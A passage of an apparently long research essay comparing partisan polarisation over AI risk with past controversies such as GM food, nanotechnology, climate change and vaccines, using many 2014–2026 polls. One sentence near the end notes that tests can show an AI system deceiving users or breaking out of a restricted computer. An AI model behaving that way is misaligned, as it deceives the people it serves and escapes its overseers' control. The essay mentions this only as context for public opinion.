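Rekker (2025), in *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, used a survey from 2022 and 2023 in which 5,306 people in ten European countries rated from 0 to 10 how far they trusted a statement by scientists that modifying plants makes farming more productive without risk to consumers' health. The statement was among the least trusted of six scientific claims. Trust in it had a correlation of only 0.03 with left–right position, compared with −0.21 for the claim that humans are changing the climate. People on the left trusted science more in general. After allowing for that, Rekker found that they trusted the GM statement less than expected,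 but the effect was tiny (0.05).

In Europe, campaigners did frighten a large enough share of the public, but no party split followed. This is evidence against the idea that Americans avoided a split only because campaigners frightened too few of them.

### Food politics since 2025

Most of these surveys predate the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement, which may lead Americans to link views on food with a political party. The movement, centred on US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., campaigns against food additives and pesticides. farmdoc daily (2025) found that about 65% of consumers had heard of MAHA and that opinions of it were related to political ideology. KFF (2026) found that 41% of adults supported it and that most of these supporters were Republicans.

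So far this has not divided people over the risks themselves. KFF also found that 75% of adults wanted more regulation of chemical additives and 64% wanted more regulation of pesticides. In April 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about banning glyphosate, a weedkiller that many GM crops are engineered to survive. It found that 70% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats supported a ban, as did 72% of MAHA supporters and 70% of other people. KFF found that voters were also nearly evenly split over which party they trusted on additives and pesticides, with 31% choosing the Democrats and 27% the Republicans.

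This continues an older pattern. Purdue University's *Americans on both sides come together over food policy* (2020) reported that the parties' supporters moved closer on several food issues between 2011 and 2018. It may not last, because most people had heard little about glyphosate in the months before the survey, and opinions based on so little information can change quickly. The movement is also too new to have affected the American party comparisons on GM food, which date from 2014 to 2017.

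### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could copy themselves. If they escaped control, they might consume all living things and leave only "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in 2000 in a widely read magazine article that proposed giving up some lines of research. In 2003 the campaign group ETC called for a moratorium on nanotechnology. Drexler later played down the danger, arguing that useful nanotechnology did not need self-replicating machines.

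The psychometric paradigm suggests that grey goo should terrify people because it is new, uncontrollable and catastrophic, but few people had it in mind when a pollster mentioned nanotechnology. Even after companies had introduced about 2,000 consumer products using nanotechnology, more than 75% of Americans said they knew little or nothing about it, a share that had not changed in over a decade. Kahan writes that environmental campaigners had "zero success" in spreading fear of nanotechnology.

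Many more people have since used nanotechnology without necessarily knowing it. The Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines carry their active ingredient in fatty nanoparticles. Opinion on those vaccines split along party lines, but the argument was never mainly about nanotechnology.

### How balanced information divided people

In the 2000s many observers expected Americans to like nanotechnology more as they heard more about it, because the few who already knew about it tended to approve of it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), by Kahan and colleagues, calls this the "familiarity hypothesis". In the researchers' own survey, 81% of those familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else.

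But people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Individualists were more likely to know about nanotechnology and less likely to worry about most risks. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that the polls had been "confusing cause with effect".

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, give the details of the experiment, which they ran online in December 2006 with 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as faster computers and better treatments for disease, and one on its risks, such as particles that might be harmful to breathe in and invisible devices for spying on people. Neither paragraph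 mentioned grey goo. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a four-point scale, on which a higher score means a more favourable view:

| Group | Definition only | With both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The extra information did not change the overall average, which counts against the familiarity hypothesis. It moved people with opposing values in opposite directions, each by 0.16 points. The parties started level and ended 0.12 points apart, but this change was not statistically significant.

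Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the Communications Failures*, wrote that readers of the balanced information "immediately splintered into highly polarized factions". That overstates the split in these averages. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1, the 0.24-point difference between the two value groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, and the difference between the parties to one of about 0.06. Kahan's 2014 survey found correlations of that size for risks that he counts as not polarised. A statistical model would show a wider split between people with more extreme values, but most people don't hold such values. The sample was also small. If each value group included about 100 of those who read both paragraphs, the change in the gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, nearly as large as the change itself.

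### From latent division to a real one

The experiment is still good evidence of latent division, a tendency to divide that appears only when people hear arguments about a subject. People can react to a technology without knowing much about it. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, note that about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% gave an opinion when asked. A poll that finds no gap between the parties may therefore show only that people have not heard the arguments yet.

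Braman and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could polarise the public as nuclear power had, though they did not think this inevitable. It had not done so by 2014. The most likely reason is that most people never encountered anything like the two paragraphs, especially not from politicians who disagreed with one another. Many parents, by contrast, heard about the HPV vaccine through news of a political fight.

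An obscure technology can become politically divisive, as fracking did. In January 2014 the Cultural Cognition Project compared it with GM food because both were novel risks. Most Americans had heard little about fracking only a few years earlier, but that spring views of it had a correlation of −0.50 with political outlook. Fracking produces oil and gas, so people could judge it by the views they already held on fossil fuels and climate change. Nanotechnology was not tied to an existing party dispute of that kind. This explanation fits both cases, but only in hindsight. Someone who had seen only the 2006 experiment would have had good reason to expect nanotechnology to become the next big party dispute.

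## How the AI debate compares with the others

Pollsters rarely ask about different risks in the same words, so the partisan gap on one subject is hard to compare with the gap on another. In the few surveys that have covered AI and other subjects on the same scale, politics predicts opinion on AI far less well than it predicts opinion on climate change. However, all of these surveys predate September 2026, when Democrats and Republicans differed clearly on some questions about AI.

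### Trust in AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They surveyed between 1,500 and 1,750 adults from a national panel in each round. They asked the climate questions in November 2023, and the questions on AI and on science in general in February 2024 and February 2025.

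Respondents rated each field on the same 13 items, from 1 to 5. The items cover whether its scientists are credible, unbiased and prudent, whether the field corrects its own mistakes, and whether it benefits people. Higher scores are more favourable. (The first row is a simple average of the 13 item scores.)

| | Climate science, 2023 | Science in general, 2025 | AI science, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
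| Average of all items | 3.26 | 3.30 | 2.97 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Avoids unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| Liberals' score minus conservatives' | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Variance explained by ideology | 31% | 17% | 2% |
| Equivalent correlation | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Respondents rated AI scientists lowest overall, mostly because they doubted the scientists' prudence and trustworthiness. They considered AI scientists nearly as competent as other scientists (3.65 against 3.91).

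Ideology and media habits had much less to do with people's ratings of AI scientists than with their ratings of climate scientists. Together they explained 49% of the variance for climate science, 38% for science in general and only 7% for AI. Ideology also helped to predict whether people wanted federal money to go to climate research or to science in general, but not to AI research. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Dror Walter concluded that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet".

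The small gap on AI may not reflect lasting agreement. Liberals viewed AI scientists more favourably than conservatives did in both surveys, but the difference fell from 0.48 to 0.28. A gap near zero can also appear while two groups are switching positions, as seems to be happening on Pew's question about AI in daily life, where Republicans were more worried in 2023 and the parties were level by 2025. Trust in AI scientists is also different from fear of AI, since a liberal who trusts them may worry more when they warn of disaster.

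### Which danger would end humanity?

In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI concerned 46% of them, nearly as many as climate change (52%) or a pandemic (53%), while nuclear weapons concerned 66%.

They look very different by party. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 people to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list:

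| Cause | Democrats | Republicans | Correlation with being a Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 56% | 55% | 0.01 |
| Climate change | 56% | 12% | 0.46 |
| A pandemic | 35% | 19% | 0.18 |
| Robots or AI | 12% | 18% | −0.08 |

The correlations use the formula for two groups of equal size. The 6-point difference on AI is within the margin of error, which is about 7 points after allowing for weighting. The limit of three choices may also have lowered the Democratic figure for AI, because a Democrat who had already picked climate change and nuclear war had only one choice left. Clearer Thinking, which also asked about a range of AI risks, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern in data from October 2025.

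Party differences over AI are relatively small even on the environment, where Democrats and Republicans usually disagree strongly. In 2025, the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago polled Americans about the environmental effects of AI and several high-emission industries (*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*). Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

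### How a 65-point gap can be small

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job than President Trump on AI regulation and seven other policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

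For two equal groups, a split of 73% against 8% gives a correlation of 0.66, about the same size as the one between political outlook and concern about global warming in Kahan's 2014 survey. But the Annenberg question is about two politicians, so Harris and Trump voters can answer it without knowing anything about the policy. They would probably also give partisan answers if the question were about road repairs. The gap therefore mostly measures loyalty to a candidate, and only its size relative to the other seven gaps provides much evidence about AI.

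The partisan gap was smaller on AI mostly because more people saw no difference between Harris and Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said Harris would have done "about the same" as Trump. Only 7% and 6% said so on immigration, and between 10% and 12% on the economy and inflation. If 22% of Democrats see no difference, the gap cannot exceed 78 points, and the actual gap was 83% of that maximum. On the other three issues, it was between 81% and 86% of the maximum. So people who saw a difference on AI were about as partisan as they were on the economy, and those who saw none could still come to see one.

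### Setting AI beside climate change

In YouGov's September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, one of the widest partisan gaps on AI risk itself. If the two groups are equal in size, this gap gives a correlation of about 0.24, which explains 6% of the variance. The correlation for global warming in 2014 was −0.65, which explains 42%. The signs of the correlations don't matter for this comparison.

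In the Kahan survey that produced the climate figure, people's party and their position on a liberal–conservative scale had a correlation of 0.64. Their ratings of global warming were therefore as closely related to their politics as these two standard measures of politics were to each other. Views of AI are not nearly as closely related to politics.

The comparison is still rough, because the surveys are 12 years apart and use different wording. YouGov's figures also sort people into two parties and two kinds of answer, while Kahan used an eight-point risk scale and a continuous measure of political outlook. Coarse categories weaken a correlation. The bell-curve conversion from the first section corrects for this and gives a correlation of about 0.37 for a 24-point gap. The uncorrected figure of 0.24 leaves out independents, 45% of whom called the risks very serious. Counting them as a third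 group of equal size, midway between the parties, lowers it to about 0.20. Depending on the correction, the correlation for AI is between a third and just over half of the one for climate change.

### Nine subjects side by side

The table brings together the cases from the earlier sections. The gaps are based on answers to different questions. Several cells also simplify a long argument. For vaccines, the level of concern refers to the vaccine itself, but the remedies are policies against the disease.

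| Subject | Level of concern | Experts | Partisan gap (points) | Visible harm so far | Remedies proposed | Industry ties to a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | High in both parties | Divided over catastrophe | 5–24 | Fraud and bias, no catastrophe | Safety rules, slowdown, bans | Companies fund both parties |
| Climate change | High among Democrats, low among Republicans | Largely agree | 42–62 | Growing | Limits on emissions | Fossil fuel companies closer to Republicans |
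| COVID-19 vaccines | High among Republicans | Largely agree | 30–51 | Rare serious side effects | Mandates | None clear |
| HPV vaccine | Mixed | Largely agree | Measured mainly by values | Rare serious side effects | School requirements | Maker gave to a Republican governor |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Agree on routine safety, less on the worst case | 10–28 | Chernobyl, few American deaths | Closing plants, building no more | Weak |
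| Social media and teenagers | High in both parties | Divided | Small on protecting children | Disputed | Age limits, parental consent | None lasting |
| Antidepressants and statins | Varied | Divided over how much they help | Rarely measured | Side effects | Warnings | None clear |
| GM food | Moderate but vague | Largely agree | About 1 | None shown to health | Labels, bans | None clear |
| Nanotechnology | Low | Little open conflict | About 6 or less | Little | Moratorium | None clear |

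Climate change and COVID-19 vaccines clearly divide the parties, and nuclear power divides them moderately. GM food, nanotechnology and the protection of children online do not divide them. AI is in between, and exactly where depends on the question.

Visible harm is a poor predictor of whether the parties will agree about a risk. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans while the parties disagreed about how dangerous it was. *Prevention is political* found that Americans' party predicted both how risky they thought the virus was and how many precautions they took. So an AI disaster would not necessarily unite the parties, because they could disagree about whether AI caused it or whom to blame.

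### Dread and disagreement among experts

Nuclear power is the best evidence that dread causes division. People find it terrifying, and the parties have disagreed about it for decades. Climate change and vaccines have the widest gaps but fit less well, because climate change builds up slowly and vaccines are familiar. Grey goo had every quality that is supposed to make a hazard frightening, yet hardly anyone took a side. Nuclear war is an even clearer exception. It was the most common choice from YouGov's list across the whole sample, but Democrats and Republicans chose it almost equally often. Dread also doesn't explain why a gap over AI and extinction opened only after 2023.

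Disagreement among experts explains partisan division even less well. Experts disagree about social media and statins, which are not partisan subjects, and largely agree about climate change, which is one. GM food does fit the explanation, because scientists largely agree that it is safe to eat and the parties do not differ over it. The measles vaccine also fits, at least so far. But most experts agree on the subjects with the widest partisan gaps.

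A narrower version of this explanation is more plausible. Polarisation may depend on how much expert disagreement the public sees, and on whether the experts on each side seem to share a political group's values. In the 2010 experiment on the HPV vaccine, readers were most divided when each side's usual argument came from an invented professor with that side's values. Americans also heard for years about a scientific debate over global warming that was much smaller than it looked. Experts on AI really do disagree, but their camps don't match the parties, and few voters could say how Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun votes.

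### Party cues

Cues from politicians fit more of the cases than any other explanation. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart on climate change in 1997, while the Clinton administration was promoting a treaty. A Democratic president signed a GM labelling bill that had passed with votes from both parties. Politicians of both parties have wanted to protect children online, and no prominent politician campaigned against nanotechnology. Voters had no conflicting signals to follow in the last three cases, and they didn't divide.

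Two recent results on AI are consistent with this explanation. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its AI for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the two argued in public. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports that 64% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans thought AI companies should be able to restrict military use. In this 40-point split, most Democrats sided with a large company against government officials. But the parties may already have differed over autonomous weapons, as their state legislators did in 2021.

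In May 2026, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). In late September, a similar question reported by Labow found almost the same share of Democrats, 76%, but only 54% of Republicans. Trump had publicly attacked warnings about AI between the two polls, and this pattern is what one would expect if Republicans were following him. But different pollsters asked the questions, and only 2% of YouGov's respondents said AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% of Labow's, so some of the change could be due to differences in method.

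Other evidence fits the party-cue explanation less well. The first partisan gap in willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine appeared before party leaders had taken clear sides on the issue. Worry about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026, although Democratic leaders had no common position on AI. Liberals may have been reacting against Trump, much as Republicans apparently reacted against Al Gore. But the explanation is hard to refute if it allows people either to follow their own leaders or to react against the other party's.

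Party cues also do not explain why the politicians disagreed in the first place. Two possible reasons are dislike of the remedies and ties to an industry.

### Unwelcome remedies and industry ties

The parties differ more over regulating AI than over whether its effect will be harmful. Regulation was also part of the disputes over climate change and the HPV vaccine. Limits on emissions would mean more regulation and higher costs for some businesses, and Republicans were more willing to accept a warming forecast when it came with a free-market solution. The HPV dispute began with plans to require the vaccine for school.

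The Politico Poll found a similar conflict in September. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters in particular prioritised staying ahead of rivals such as China.

Many strict remedies have not divided the parties. Republican states have been among the keenest to adopt a minimum age for social media, which restricts large companies and their users. About 70% of each party would ban glyphosate. Schools required the measles vaccine for decades without much partisan conflict, whereas paracetamol became a party issue although nobody has to take it. Republicans seem to object more to a rule for business when it would enlarge the federal government or slow the economy.

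The same is true of AI. In 2025 the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked voters three times about federal laws that would override state rules on AI, and voters in both parties overwhelmingly opposed them. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), from a consultancy that tests political messages, found that people supported six proposed policies, such as a compulsory "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If dislike of the remedies were making people doubt the danger, the doubters should have been much less supportive of the policies. However, this is the consultancy's summary of its own work, and people who weren't worried could still have supported the policies less than those who were.

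Ties between an industry and a party explain polarisation over climate change well. Fossil fuel companies give most of their political money to Republicans, whose states also produce much of the country's oil, gas and coal. The same ties explain the divide over fracking. A third good case is hard to find. Merck gave money to a Republican governor, but resistance to its HPV vaccine came mainly from conservatives. Seed companies defeated GM labelling proposals in Democratic states without making GM food a Republican cause. Social media companies were unpopular with Republicans in 2021 and much closer to the Trump administration four years later, but both parties wanted to restrict what the companies offer children throughout that period.

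AI companies disagree with one another about regulation, and the two rival networks of super PACs each support candidates from both parties. This makes it hard for either party to become the party of AI, but each party could adopt a favourite company. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests how that might happen, with Democrats defending Anthropic and Republicans preferring laboratories that work with the administration.

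None of the five explanations fits every case. Cues explain the cases best. Objections to the remedy help explain why leaders divide, but mainly when the remedy threatens growth or expands federal power. It would be easy to make almost any explanation appear to fit, because there are only nine cases and the outcomes of eight are already known.

### The case that AI will follow climate change

People who work on AI safety have worried about this comparison for years. *AI politics polarization and chaos* predicts that research on making AI safe will become as controversial as climate science, with the left in favour of regulation and the right against it, and suggests an alliance with liberal activists. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* argues that American issues now become partisan almost by default and that AI safety has so far been an exception. It warns that if one party came to oppose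 all safety measures, there would be little long-term hope of preventing the worst dangers. The two papers' recommendations conflict, because an alliance with the left might win support sooner but would also send the kind of cue that could turn Republicans away.

Other writers compare AI with climate change on different grounds. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren points out that both debates involve a point of no return. *The current AI strategic landscape* likens the two because the public and experts are on one side, and companies and governments are on the other. That split would make campaigners' work hard, but it isn't partisan, and it might even unite voters of both parties.

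The best evidence for the partisan prediction is how quickly opinion has moved. Between 2023 and September 2026, liberals went from slightly less worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity to much more worried, a change of 20 points in about three and a half years. The partisan gap over whether humans cause global warming grew by 42 points between 2001 and 2026, so at its average pace a 20-point change took about 12 years. The 17-point gap on AI in 2026 is close to the 20-point gap on climate change in 2001.

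The AI figures compare ideological groups in only two polls, which is too few to project a trend reliably. Answers about climate change and AI also mean different things. By 2026, only 21% of Republicans accepted that human activity was the main cause of warming, while a small majority of them thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans and Democrats disagree about how serious the danger from AI is, but most Republicans do not deny that it exists.

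The remedies are perhaps a better reason to expect AI politics to resemble climate politics. Slowing AI would have an immediate economic cost but protect against a future danger, and countries that did not slow down would share the benefit. Senators of both parties objected to a climate treaty on the same grounds in 1997, and the objection became mainly Republican only a decade or more later.

### The case that AI will resemble social media

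Social media shows that voters can agree about a technology while experts argue about it. Parents of both parties have seen their children use it, politicians of both parties have found it easy to attack, and few voters defend the companies. Much of this applies to AI. In March 2026, 79% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*. Voters of both parties have also turned against data centres.

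But the parties still fight over what adults may post there. They may well divide over AI in a similar way, agreeing on keeping humans in control and on children's chatbots, but disagreeing over military use, the environment and the pace of development. Polls already show many of those disagreements.

The debate over social media is therefore probably the better guide to the debate over AI's everyday harms, where the remedies are specific and the victims are easy to picture, while climate change is the better guide to the debate over a national slowdown in AI development. The debate over existential risk could follow either pattern, because the proposed remedies range from safety tests, which some Republican senators support, to a complete ban on superintelligence.

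Most voters have also not yet had to take a side on AI. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People can hold an alarming belief casually when nothing they do depends on it. If AI becomes a leading election issue, some voters will hear their party's position for the first time and may change their own.

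### What is unusual about AI

The most obvious difference is that some of the people building AI say it might kill everyone. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate research, and Merck did not warn parents about its own vaccine. Warnings from AI developers persuade some people more than others, even though they seem to go against the companies' interests. Engagious first tried telling people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

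Simple party loyalty doesn't explain that result well, since Musk spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024. Conservatives may have suspected, as some of Trump's allies do, that the companies want rules that keep out competitors. The test presented the three names together, so it cannot show whether a warning from Musk alone would have done better. The lesson for campaigners is that the most expert witnesses may not be the most convincing, and that a Republican governor or a pastor might do more to persuade conservatives.

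Nobody can check the risk of extinction from AI against regular observations. Climate scientists can compare their forecasts with the temperature every year, and drug regulators can count side effects. Tests can show that an AI system deceives its users or breaks out of a restricted computer, but people will disagree about what such behaviour implies for a much more powerful system. This leaves more room for trust and group loyalty to affect what people believe, even when everyone has read the same test results.

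AI also has a wider range of uses than nuclear reactors, which make electricity, or vaccines, which prevent disease. It writes homework, selects military targets, diagnoses illness and may replace its users at work. Each use belongs to an existing policy field with its own history of party politics, which makes a single nationwide split less likely and a series of smaller ones more likely.

Finally, AI is changing faster than public opinion usually does. The parties had decades to settle their positions on nuclear power and climate change, while the reactors and the physics stayed much the same. An AI system that alarms people this year may look harmless compared with the next one, and a politician who calls the danger a hoax could have to explain a serious accident before the next election. Unlike reactors or vaccines, AI can also be used to influence the debate about it. *AI politics polarization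 and chaos* predicts that anyone with a grudge will be able to use AI to create large numbers of fake accounts and harass opponents.
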